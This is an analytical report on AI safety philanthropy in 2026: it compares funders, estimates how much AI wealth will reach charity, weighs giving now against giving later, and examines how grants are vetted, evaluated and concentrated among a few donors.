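| Macroscopic | AI systems learn to avoid conflict with each other | Research on cooperation between AI systems | Systems that are safe alone also prove safe together |
| Longview Philanthropy | Private donors fill gaps that the largest funders leave | Policy advocacy, national projects | The largest funders would have paid anyway |
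| Transformative AI Fund | New organisations let the field use more money | First grants, usually under $150,000 | Few of the projects survive or find other funders |
| Manifund | People in the field spot good projects early | Small grants by regrantors | Later funders reject most of the projects |
| Humanity AI | People affected by AI help to set its rules | Unions, schools, civil society | Employers and legislators ignore them |

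Most of these claims are compatible. A university can study deceptive models while a campaign group presses for a law. But each funder still has to choose which work to fund next.

### Slow AI down or make it safer

Geoffrey Irving, who runs the alignment organisation Resolution, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in roughly two to three years. In June 2026 he told the podcast host Tom Reed that the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. A three-year research project that starts in 2027 would finish after he expects superintelligence to arrive. The best argument for slowing AI development is that even excellent research can't help if it is finished too late.

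Tallinn said on the podcast Manifold that he fears an AI that can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help, and so no longer needs people.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI self-improvement and check each other's compliance, then spend a decade solving alignment. Rodriguez and Cox note that even with this slowdown, change would feel faster than in any period in history, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

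The best argument for research is that it helps whether or not such a deal happens. Developers will need better safeguards soon if there is no deal, and the extra decade a deal would bring is valuable only if researchers use it well. Research also doesn't require rival governments to trust each other's inspections. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic favours measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, because companies are more likely to adopt them. But the safeguards that matter most may be slow and expensive, and critics think Anthropic's employees have an obvious motive to prefer cheap ones.

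Funders also disagree about which research to support. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* is mostly unenthusiastic about interpretability, tests such as METR's, and academics who have not engaged with the case for superintelligence risk. Schmidt Sciences funds a good deal of such work. The strategy instead favors backing determined individuals with strong views of their own.

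*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026. Anthropic then delayed its next system's pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when disappointing investors could have been costly. This is good evidence that a lab will sometimes accept a delay for safety. But the delay is only about six weeks, Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, and its smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay is also weak evidence on whether funders should prefer restrictions or research, because Anthropic is using the time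 to move dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and the delay will be worth much more if that work succeeds.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks only a law can make every company comply. He wants developers to assess the risks before each new training run and a regulator to have the power to ban the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These ideas resemble the speed limits and vetoes that Tallinn was already asking for, although nobody has shown that his grants persuaded the companies.

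The companies' proposals are not yet law. The EU's AI Act doesn't cap how fast AI may advance, and enforcement is too recent to tell whether the Act changes what companies build.

A donor who is unsure which approach is better can look at what other people will fund. In a reply to Kaufman (2025), *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, David Manheim expected Anthropic's stock market listing to bring money for interpretability but probably not for campaigns to pause AI. If he is right, the marginal value of research grants will fall faster than that of grants to campaigns, and the undecided donor should lean towards the campaigns.

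### New groups or bigger ones

EA Funds wants new organisations to be ready before a large amount of AI money arrives. It believes the number of people willing to start one depends partly on how hard early funding is to find. It also prefers open applications to deciding in advance what should exist, since applicants may propose things no funder has thought of.

Absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field can spend well, takes time to build. Suppose that a new group starts with five people, doubles its staff every year and spends $200,000 per person. Its budget after three years is:

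5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × $200,000 = $8 million

The field would need 125 such groups to use another $1 billion a year. If they all started three years from now, the money would arrive long before they were ready to use it.

Established organisations have managers, accountants and a record that donors can check. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that AI donors do not need to build a whole new infrastructure, because 1.8 million American nonprofits already use about $600 billion in donations each year. This argument is sound for causes such as job training, but very few of those nonprofits could supervise alignment research.

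The essay *what if the third wave is a puddle*, which is mostly about global health, argues for using charities that can grow quickly, because new organisations take years to test and expand, so starting them today cannot solve next year's problem. In a comment on the essay, someone from GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, estimated that it could use about $1 billion in the next 12 months. Another commenter doubted that GiveDirectly could do much more than double its spending in a year, and put its record at $250 million. AI safety has nothing comparable, because a research group whose funding doubles still has to find people who can do the research.

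The second commenter said donors had asked him three times in six months whether he could take something like an extra $3 million to $5 million immediately. He worries that such questions will tempt charities into activities they know little about. Proven organisations face this risk as much as new ones, because a good record in testing models is weak evidence that a group can run a training programme.

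Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, also thinks grantmakers can focus too much on moving money. He would rather improve the field's ability to notice important ideas that others underrate and act on them decisively, and he does not consider evaluation time the main obstacle to spending billions well. If all 125 groups in the example copied the same mediocre research plan, they would spend $1 billion without reducing the risk much. But organisations are still necessary, because someone who notices a neglected problem needs people to work on it.

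Funders can also combine the two approaches by backing an experienced person who starts a new organisation. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute before Coefficient Giving backed his new organisation, Resolution. His experience made Resolution much less risky to fund than a new organisation with an unknown founder.

### How much AI money is coming?

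Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, counted three sources, using company valuations from May 2026:

OpenAI Foundation: 26% × $850 billion ≈ $220 billion

Anthropic's founders: 80% × 13% × $900 billion ≈ $90 billion

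Anthropic's employees: about $60 billion

The total is about $370 billion, and she assumed donors would want to spend 10% of it each year. For her higher figure, she assumed that the valuations double and donors spend 15% a year. The table shows how much the results depend on the spending rate. The last column shows what AI safety would receive if it got 5% of the money, a share chosen only for illustration.

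| Assumption | Giving per year | AI safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Donors spend 1.2% | $4.4B | $0.2B |
| Donors spend 5% | $18.5B | $0.9B |
| Donors spend 10% | $37B | $1.9B |
| Valuations double and donors spend 15% | $111B | $5.6B |

At 10%, AI safety would gain more than Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026, and at 1.2% it would gain about as much as Longview's target for the year.

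Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly cites the lowest rate and doubts that close to $50 billion a year will be given away. He says the ultra-wealthy usually give away about 1.2% of their assets annually, according to Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*. Stanford political theorist Rob Reich cites similar rates in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* But these rates are shares of a rich person's total wealth, while Ransohoff counts only money that foundations hold or that people have pledged to charity. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, considers 10% plausible but warns that the total depends on two volatile companies.

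Ransohoff's estimates for Anthropic already look low. When the company went public, the founders' promise was worth about a quarter more than she had assumed, and Anthropic has since put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. That stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, according to Canelakes, but Anthropic has not announced when the fund will pay anything out. Anthropic's share price also moves quickly. TechCrunch valued the fund, employees' pledges and the company match at $156 billion on 19 November, and four days later the same shares were worth about $144 billion.

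Her spending rate looks too high for the first few years. It implies that the OpenAI Foundation will give about $22 billion a year, but the foundation had paid out less than $200 million by late September 2026. It is still hiring and may speed up, but even a very rich donor needs time to hire good grantmakers. Berger expects it to become a private foundation eventually, which would require it to pay out about 5% a year.

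Sceptics have made mistakes too. In a reply to Kaufman in December 2025, Michael Dickens guessed that Anthropic had a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never doing so. It went public 11 months later.

### Spend now or wait

Suppose that other donors give a group of projects $10 million this year and will give them $100 million in three years. If the value of a gift depends on the percentage it adds to the projects' budget, $1 million achieves:

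Now: $1 million ÷ $10 million = 10%

In three years: $1 million ÷ $100 million = 1%

A donor who waited and invested the money at 7% a year would end up with only $1.23 million. To match the effect of giving now, the money would have to grow to $10 million, more than doubling every year.

Kaufman used similar reasoning when he considered dipping into his savings to give more in 2025. He runs a project and knows that expanding takes time. A charity that can hire this year will be better prepared to use a large grant later. EA Funds cites Coefficient as a precedent for spending early. In 2026 Coefficient raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected other donors to follow.

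Large funders' ability to plan ahead also weakens the argument. As Vasco Grilo pointed out to Kaufman, a funder that expects a large influx of money can spend more of its own now, until no year offers much better opportunities than another. Coefficient's AI giving is already growing quickly, and the more it spends early, the less a small donor gains by giving early too.

A crash would favour donors who waited. Suppose that there is a one-in-four chance that other funding falls to $2 million instead of rising to $100 million. The expected effect of giving $1 million in three years is then:

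¼ × 50% + ¾ × 1% ≈ 13%

This is more than the 10% from giving now, because the money would keep projects alive when they had few other donors. AI safety had such a crash in 2022, when FTX collapsed. People had been planning huge projects, but most of the money for them never arrived. *What if the third wave is a puddle* considers a smaller wave the most likely outcome and warns that charities that hire too early may have to lay people off later. It recommends reversible plans, such as renting an office for a year instead of buying one.

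Waiting also gives donors time to learn which research works. Donors who expect AI systems to do much of the safety research may want to save money to buy computing time for those systems. But if superintelligence arrives as soon as Irving expects, waiting three years may be too long. A sensible compromise is to give now and let the charity keep part of the money in reserve.

### What evidence could settle

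Funders could learn a lot by following new and established organisations for several years, including those that fail. They could compare how many projects survive, whether independent funders support them later, and whether developers use their work. This would be much better than picking out successes with hindsight, though it would not measure the reduction in risk.

The amount of new money will also become clearer. The founders' restrictions on selling Anthropic shares last until November 2027 at the latest, and after that funders can estimate the founders' spending rate from their actual gifts instead of guessing. The best time to give will still depend on forecasts of how soon AI will become dangerous and whether the money will keep coming.

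The choice between slowing AI and making it safer is harder to settle. Researchers can test whether safeguards hold for new models, and governments can try out inspections of data centres, but no experiment can show in advance whether the United States and China would keep an agreement for ten years. Funders also value different things. A slowdown could delay new medicines, and some people would accept the delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction while others would not. With better evidence, they could agree on the size of the reduction and still disagree about how many years of medical progress it is worth.

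## How the funders vet grants and report results

Most funders publish much more about where their money went than about what it achieved. Few have tracked a whole group of grantees, including the unsuccessful ones, to see what became of them.

Suppose a fund gives a researcher $50,000 to build a test for deceptive AI models. Before paying, its staff can check that the payment is legal and that experts respect her work. They can publish their reasons for choosing her. Two years later, they can find out whether she finished the test and whether anyone uses it. A fund can do one of these things well and neglect the others, and neither careful vetting nor excellent reasons for a grant show that the test was useful.

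### What outsiders can see

The table draws on the funders' own publications and on the bulletin that Manifund updated on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Check before payment | Reasons published | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several evaluators, then the donor | Amounts by panel, rarely reasons | Grant totals |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Managers' scores, then checks by CEA | Explanations of many grants up to March 2024 | Little beyond an outside review in 2021 |
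| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time head with advisers | First report due by the end of 2026 | None yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | Two staff members, then legal and governance checks | Full reports, mostly for donors only | Later reviews, mostly private |
| Founders Pledge | Its own researchers | What the grants pay for | Some outputs, no estimates of risk reduction |
| Manifund | Legality and mission, while regrantors judge quality | A public reason for each regrant | Some grantees' reports and selected successes |
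| BlueDot Impact | Short application form | Criteria and totals | Money later raised by incubator participants |
| Schmidt Sciences | Staff and outside experts | Criteria and project titles | No findings in its project list |
| Future of Life Institute | Due diligence that can continue after an offer | Purpose of the grants it lists | Its own account of its influence on EU law |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | One grantmaker | Nothing on most grants | Running totals |

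In its 2025 list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives the sum each panel recommended for each organisation, but usually describes the purpose only as general support. For example, the Freedom Track directed $1,002,000 to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, while the Main Track directed $12,000, and the list gives no reason for the difference.

Some large grants do not appear in public lists. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's database leaves out its grants to Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, as well as more than $70 million for Redwood Research. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but had not published a list by November.

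The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explained its decisions more fully than most, but had trouble keeping this up. In the November 2019 edition of *Long-Term Future Fund*, the managers said they had lacked time to write in as much detail as before. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described *July 2021*, their report on 18 grants, as "substantially delayed". The last narrative report covers grants up to March 2024, more than two years before the fund closed. The part-time managers probably had to choose between explaining old grants and evaluating new ones.

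Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 LTFF grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to describe their grants publicly. One manager said that few of these requests concerned dangerous information, and that most of the grantees did not want to be publicly linked to the effective altruism community. A commenter suggested letting junior researchers with small grants stay anonymous but expecting more openness about large grants.

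### What became of 23 grants

The most systematic public study of outcomes is more than five years old. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked for evidence of what 23 grantees had done with $803,650. They had received the money in the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so they had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere compared each result with what one might have expected when the fund made the grant:

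| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. The true share depends on the six that Sempere could not judge:

If all six failed: 11 ÷ 23 ≈ 48%

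If all six succeeded: 17 ÷ 23 ≈ 74%

Sempere himself put the success rate at 30% to 40%, which is closer to the successful grants' share of the money, about 41%. He found this intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The six unclear grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, so he knew least about some of the largest grants.

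Judging grants against expectations is awkward, because a speculative project can exceed low expectations without being worth its cost. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view. Miles also had income from supporters, so the fund could not take full credit for the views, but Sempere thought even 30 cents would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected, although nobody knew whether the viewers became researchers or donors, or changed society in some other way.

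Another $50,000 went to a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rational thinking and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre open until it became financially independent in 2020. By 2021 the centre was running 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but relied mostly on the organiser's account.

He spent little time on most grants, usually searching Google and two online forums without contacting the grantees. When he did follow up, he found that some people who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. This is a reason to fund people with a record, though a fund that always did so would exclude anyone who could not afford to start unpaid.

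Sempere shared his individual ratings with some of the fund's managers but did not publish them. He worried that a negative review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the review was wrong. This was fair to the grantees, but it means outsiders can check only two of his 23 judgements. By 2021 the LTFF also had different managers and many more applications, so his results are weak evidence about its later grants.

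Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done such a review. In 2023 the fund's managers said they were working on retrospective evaluations, mostly with outside groups to reduce bias, and expected to publish them eventually. Manifund's retrospective on its impact certificates is narrower than Sempere's study, but it is credible because Manifund reported that most of its trials had disappointed. Grantmaking.ai published a retrospective in August 2026, only a month after its round closed, which was too early to know what the grantees would achieve.

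### Assessing the funds instead of the grants

Most donors cannot review dozens of small grants themselves. Giving What We Can assesses the organisations that choose these grants, checking whether a fund is among the most cost-effective places to give for a particular cause. It allocates its own Risks and Resilience Fund on the advice of grantmakers that pass this assessment, which from 2023 were the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund.

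These assessments gave small donors an independent opinion, but by August 2026 both funds were closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the organisation will not extend its trust in the LTFF to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for an assessment. The results are due in December, but even if they are good, donors will still lack a current recommendation for a fund that concentrates on AI safety.

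Giving What We Can plans more assessments in early 2027, and EA Funds has agreed to let it assess the Transformative AI Fund. Until then, Giving What We Can will hold back at least part of the donations it receives from October 2026 onward. If no fund passes, Giving What We Can's researchers expect to choose projects themselves, with help from outside experts.

Waiting is a problem if projects need the money now. But the Transformative AI Fund had published no grants by November, so an assessment in 2026 could have judged little except its plans and staff. Donors who do not want to wait for a recommendation can still give directly to the fund or to Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund.

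### Two withdrawn grants

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that FLI had learned about the newspaper's positions during due diligence, a few months after making the offer, and had immediately withdrawn it.

FLI can fairly say that its process worked, because the checks stopped the grant. It makes sense to save time-consuming checks for proposals that are likely to be funded, but FLI could have quickly looked at Nya Dagbladet's articles before it made an offer. An offer from a well-known institute can help an applicant even if the money never arrives.

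In 2025, SFF recommended $258,000 for AI alignment research led by John Wentworth, with support from both the Main Track and the Freedom Track. It recommended him again in September 2026 but withdrew the recommendation three days after announcing it. Manifund reports that SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the money. Wentworth responded on 8 October in *On Kink & Status in the Rationalist Community*, which Shapira links to in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*.

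Donors do not owe anyone a grant, and SFF's other grantees could suffer if the public connected them with statements they reject. SFF also announced the decision instead of quietly dropping a name from the list. But Wentworth's research had not become worse in three days, and if researchers can lose their funding for breaching values that a funder has not spelled out, others may become afraid to speak freely, especially if few other funders would support them.

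Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which helps run the rounds, says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In the explanation Manifund quotes, SFF appealed to its values more generally. Funders could make such decisions easier to defend by publishing their standards before people apply and hearing from the grantee before announcing a withdrawal.

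A shared procedure might also help, since several funders often support the same people. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026), who evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, asks which grants from 2022 did the most harm and how Lightcone Commons could do better. He would like somewhere to report problems in the AI safety community, but does not know how to keep it from discouraging people from speaking or acting freely. Austin Chen of Manifund proposed an "AI safety court" with findings that events and other programmes could use. One body could investigate more thoroughly than ten funders working separately, but a mistaken verdict could cost someone all their funding at once.

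### Why results are hard to measure

A fund that depends on rare successes needs a long record before anyone can tell whether its judgement is good. Suppose one fund finds an outstanding project in 1% of its grants and a better fund in 2%. After 300 grants each, the weaker fund should have about three such projects and the better one about six. But there is an 18% chance that the weaker fund has five or more, and a 28% chance that the better one has four or fewer. The LTFF never recorded 300 grants in a year, and by the time a fund has made that many, different people may be running it.

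Results can also take years to appear. If a grant helps a student become a researcher, her first important paper may come long after the fund's last report. Policy work can seem useless for years and then matter a great deal when a government suddenly needs a draft law. A failed campaign may still have prevented a worse law.

It is even harder to know what would have happened without the money. A funder with more good applicants than it can afford could compare the projects it funds with those it turns down. In 2028, for example, someone could check what had become of all 91 projects that reviewers endorsed in the grantmaking.ai round. If 20 of the 33 funded projects were still running, compared with 29 of the 58 unfunded ones, the grants would seem to have raised the survival rate from 50% to 61%. The reviewers may have picked the strongest projects first, which would exaggerate the effect.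 Drawing lots among applicants of similar quality would give a fairer comparison.

Outsiders cannot easily judge confidential projects, but a funder could let an independent reviewer read a random sample of its private files and publish only the overall findings.

### Cheaper evidence

Follow-on funding is easy to count. BlueDot says that the 50 past participants in its Incubator Week have raised more than $10 million from other sources, and the grantmaker and incubator Halcyon Futures reports $500 million for the organisations it has supported, according to Manifund. A second funder's decision is useful evidence if that funder investigates independently, but much weaker if it trusts the first funder's judgement or uses the same advisers. Counting follow-on funding also favours projects that are good at raising money.

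A more modest measure is whether grantees finished what they planned, such as publishing a paper, running a course or building a tool. Sempere thought a fund could partly automate reviews like his by using the reports grantees already send to CEA. Completion rates would show how much of the planned work people finish, but not whether it mattered.

Surveys can find benefits that do not appear online, such as a new job or a collaboration that began at a workshop. Grantees who hope for more money have a reason to exaggerate, so an outside group should run the survey and report the answers anonymously. It should also try to reach people who have left the field, since satisfied grantees are more likely to reply.

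Longview's grantmakers write down numerical predictions before they recommend a grant, which makes it possible to test their judgement later. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. If a grantmaker gives a 70% chance that a team will release its tests within a year, the score is:

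Released: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

Not released: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An average over 100 forecasts would show whether a grantmaker's confidence is justified, but not whether the released tests made AI safer. A cautious grantmaker could also improve the average by predicting only easy things. Still, Longview could publish its average without naming any grantee, and donors would learn much more from that than from the total amount of money Longview moves.

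### Evaluators who work in the field

People who work on AI safety are often the best judges of a technical proposal, but they also know the applicants and sometimes work with them. Two senior members of MIRI, Nate Soares and chief executive Malo Bourgon, sat on SFF's six-person Main Track panel in 2025. MIRI received a small sum from that panel, which suggests that they did not use their positions to fund their employer.

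A rule against judging one's own employer does not cover every connection. The Main Track also directed $251,000 to the Eisenstat Research Program, which was to receive half of its total grant through MIRI. This is a minor conflict, because a charity that passes money on to a project benefits much less than the project does. However, SFF's list does not show whether Soares or Bourgon took part in the decision. Outsiders can examine such ties only if they know who the evaluators are, and three of the 12 Recommenders in 2025 and two of the 12 in 2026 stayed anonymous. Anonymity protects them from angry applicants, but SFF could still publish a note whenever an evaluator stays out of a decision.

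SFF's new advisory panel raises a similar problem. After the dispute over the 2026 round, SFC asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants that might do harm as well as good. It has named four of them, including FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation, all SFF grantees in 2025. They can recognise risks that a part-time evaluator would miss, but they may also be judging competitors for the same money. SFC says the panel cannot approve or veto grants, which limits the damage a biased opinion could do.

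Some evaluators also recruit applicants. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and was on the Main Track in 2026, urged his audience to apply. This can attract people whom grantmakers would otherwise never meet. It may also bring in applicants who share the evaluator's views, so another Recommender should check any applicants the evaluator already knows.

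Using only complete outsiders would avoid most of these conflicts, but outsiders might not recognise a good alignment proposal. They are more useful after a grant is paid, when they can check whether the project finished its work and who uses it. Even Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000, of the 28 in his two rounds, because he saw a conflict of interest. A reviewer from outside the community could have included them.

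## How much diversification the smaller funders provide

A charity with five funders can still lose nearly all its money at once if one funder provides most of it, if all five trust the same adviser, or if their fortunes depend on the same share price. Smaller funders can therefore give the field more sources of money without adding much independent judgement or protecting it from a crash that would make those funders all poorer.

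### Counting the money

The funders in Manifund's table gave $566.2 million in 2025, and 72% of it came from Coefficient Giving. Their expected giving for 2026 totals $1.852 billion, and Coefficient's share of that is 54%.

Coefficient's share alone does not show how the other funders divide the rest. A common measure of concentration is the effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Three funders of equal size count as three:

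1 ÷ (⅓² + ⅓² + ⅓²) = 3

Eight funders have a 2025 figure above zero, but their sizes are so unequal that they count as fewer than two:

1 ÷ (0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002²) ≈ 1.8

The same calculation gives 3.0 for 2026. The table shows how the results change under other assumptions.

| Calculation | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 1.8 |
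| 2025, with Coefficient's own total of $351M | 69% | 2.0 |
| 2026, Manifund's forecasts | 54% | 3.0 |
| 2026, counting Moskovitz's other gifts with Coefficient's | 56% | 2.9 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.4 |
| 2026, with both changes | 65% | 2.3 |

Double counting makes little difference. Moskovitz's other gifts are his $29 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $5 million he planned to give through Lightcone Commons. BlueDot's $11 million is less than 1% of the 2026 total, even if all of it came from Coefficient. The $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation matters much more. Almost half of the fall in Coefficient's share depends on it, and the foundation has not published its AI grants.

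Coefficient Giving reports its $150 million for biosecurity separately from the $1 billion. If the $1 billion included that money, Coefficient's share would be about 50% and the effective number 3.4. The $1 billion does include commitments that will take years to pay out, so it overstates Coefficient's share of a single year's spending.

The 2026 forecasts for funders other than Moskovitz and Tuna add up to about $818 million, more than the table's total for all funders in 2025. If the OpenAI Foundation is also excluded, they add up to $568 million, almost exactly the 2025 total. Some of these forecasts are upper limits or targets, but they suggest that the field as a whole could survive the loss of its largest donor.

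The largest AI safety organisations might not be able to replace Coefficient's funding with grants from smaller funders. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than any of Macroscopic, Astralis or SFF expects to give in total in 2026. A group that needs $1 million a year has many more potential funders.

### FAR AI's five supporters

In January 2026 the research group FAR AI announced that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the group's main supporters as Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. FAR AI expects this mix of funders to protect its independence and help it withstand changes in funding.

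One funder provided nearly all the money. Longterm Wiki (2026), a website that copies public grant records, lists a Coefficient grant to FAR AI of $28.675 million over three years, dated September 2025. If the commitments came to $30 million, Coefficient's share was:

$28.675 million ÷ $30 million ≈ 96%

That gives FAR AI an effective number of about 1.1 funders. The true total, given as "over $30 million", may be somewhat higher but is unlikely to be $40 million. SFF recommended $919,000, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge that FAR AI could collect only if other people donated. The Georgetown centre has itself received grants from Coefficient.

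If Coefficient did not renew its grant, SFF's $919,000 would make up for the loss for about five weeks. FAR AI is also using the new money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, so it will have more salaries to pay when the grant ends. The smaller grants are still worth having, because a funder that already knows the team can increase its support faster than a new one could.

### When two funders choose the same group

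Coefficient and SFF both support several of the same groups, including FAR AI. The table shows three of these groups for which Longterm Wiki has copied Coefficient's grant record, including on its pages *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* and *AI Standards Lab*.

| Group | SFF, 2025 round | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $28.7M over three years |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $572,000 | $11.5M over two years |
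| AI Standards Lab | $328,000, shared with a partner | $200,000 |

The AI Standards Lab would keep a useful part of its income if either funder left. The policy institute is in much the same position as FAR AI, because the amount SFF recommended would replace Coefficient's grant for about five weeks.

Public records give only a minimum for the overlap, because Coefficient's database leaves out some of its largest grants. Coefficient has named RAND and MATS as grantees. A reader commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of five groups that Scott Alexander had called underfunded. Four of the five, METR, MATS, Palisade Research and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, are on SFF's 2025 list. Adding RAND and the three groups in the table makes about eight shared grantees, for which SFF recommended $5.6 million, or 16%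 of its round.

The real figure is surely higher. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient wrote that many of the groups in SFF's latest batch were previous Coefficient grantees that his team was happy to fund generously. He said he was unfamiliar with many of the others, which is good evidence that SFF finds groups outside Coefficient's usual circle.

A shared grantee is safer if each funder gives enough to keep its core staff employed and would continue without the other. Two grants also provide two opinions if the funders investigate separately. Imagine that each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects. The chance that both reject the same good project depends on how often the second simply follows the first:

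Never: 30% × 30% = 9%

Half the time: 30% × (½ + ½ × 30%) ≈ 20%

Always: 30%

A commenter suggested that Coefficient should tell SFF why it had not fully funded particular applicants. This would help SFF avoid funding something Coefficient was about to fund anyway, or backing a group with a hidden problem. But if SFF's evaluators simply deferred to Coefficient's doubts, good projects would lose their second chance at funding. Coefficient could share facts, such as the size of a pending grant, and withhold its overall rating until SFF's evaluators had formed their own.

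### One donor with many judges, many donors with one

Tallinn contributed $34.1 million to SFF's main round in 2026, almost the same as the $34.3 million SFF recommended that he give in 2025. Moskovitz therefore accounts for almost all of the round's growth. His money increased support for SFF's grantees but made SFF less independent of the field's main donor.

Lightcone Commons was similarly linked to Moskovitz at its launch. Tallinn would give $10 million only if other funders gave another $10 million. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and the other funders on the first list planned to give at least $9.3 million combined. Without Moskovitz, they might have fallen just short of Tallinn's condition. The round later grew to about $45 million, so Moskovitz's share probably became less important.

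These grants still come from Moskovitz's fortune, but he does not choose them through Coefficient, so they add a separate judgement about what to fund. An SFF evaluator can persuade him to fund something that Coefficient's staff rejected or never saw.

Coefficient's advisory work reduces diversification. Muehlhauser says some of the other funders it advises could give billions. If they follow the advice, a grantee with ten supporters may still depend on one team's opinion, and that team's mistakes can spread to all the donors. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked Coefficient to reflect on it publicly.

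BlueDot depends on Coefficient for much of its money but runs its own selection. Coefficient's $25.6 million grant is about 36% of the $71 million that BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised, not counting the later grant for the career programme. BlueDot could probably survive without Coefficient, but it would have to scale back its plan to grow from 20 people to about 50.

The same people also evaluate grants for several funders. At least seven of the 15 evaluators at Lightcone Commons have chosen or advised on grants elsewhere:

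- Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander for SFF
- Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh for the Long-Term Future Fund
- Lowe Lundin for Astralis and the Transformative AI Fund
- Richard Ngo for Manifund

JueYan Zhang of the Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences, and his fund provided 39% of the money that passed through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. An applicant who has annoyed one of these people may encounter the same person at another funder. But the seven often disagree, and neither Lightcone Commons nor Manifund requires them to reach a joint decision, so their separate budgets still provide more diversification than a group whose members needed one another's approval.

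### What others kept going

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several subjects, which by most accounts included whether AI systems have morally important experiences and community building among rationalists (the circle around Lightcone Infrastructure and MIRI). The decision affected a small part of its giving but a large part of some groups' income.

Other funders covered some of the gap. Longview opened a private fund for digital sentience, and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a combined $2.9 million for Lightcone and MIRI, 8.5% of its round. Manifund's regrantors also supported Lightcone. SFF also recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank of the kind Coefficient has said Good Ventures is reluctant to fund.

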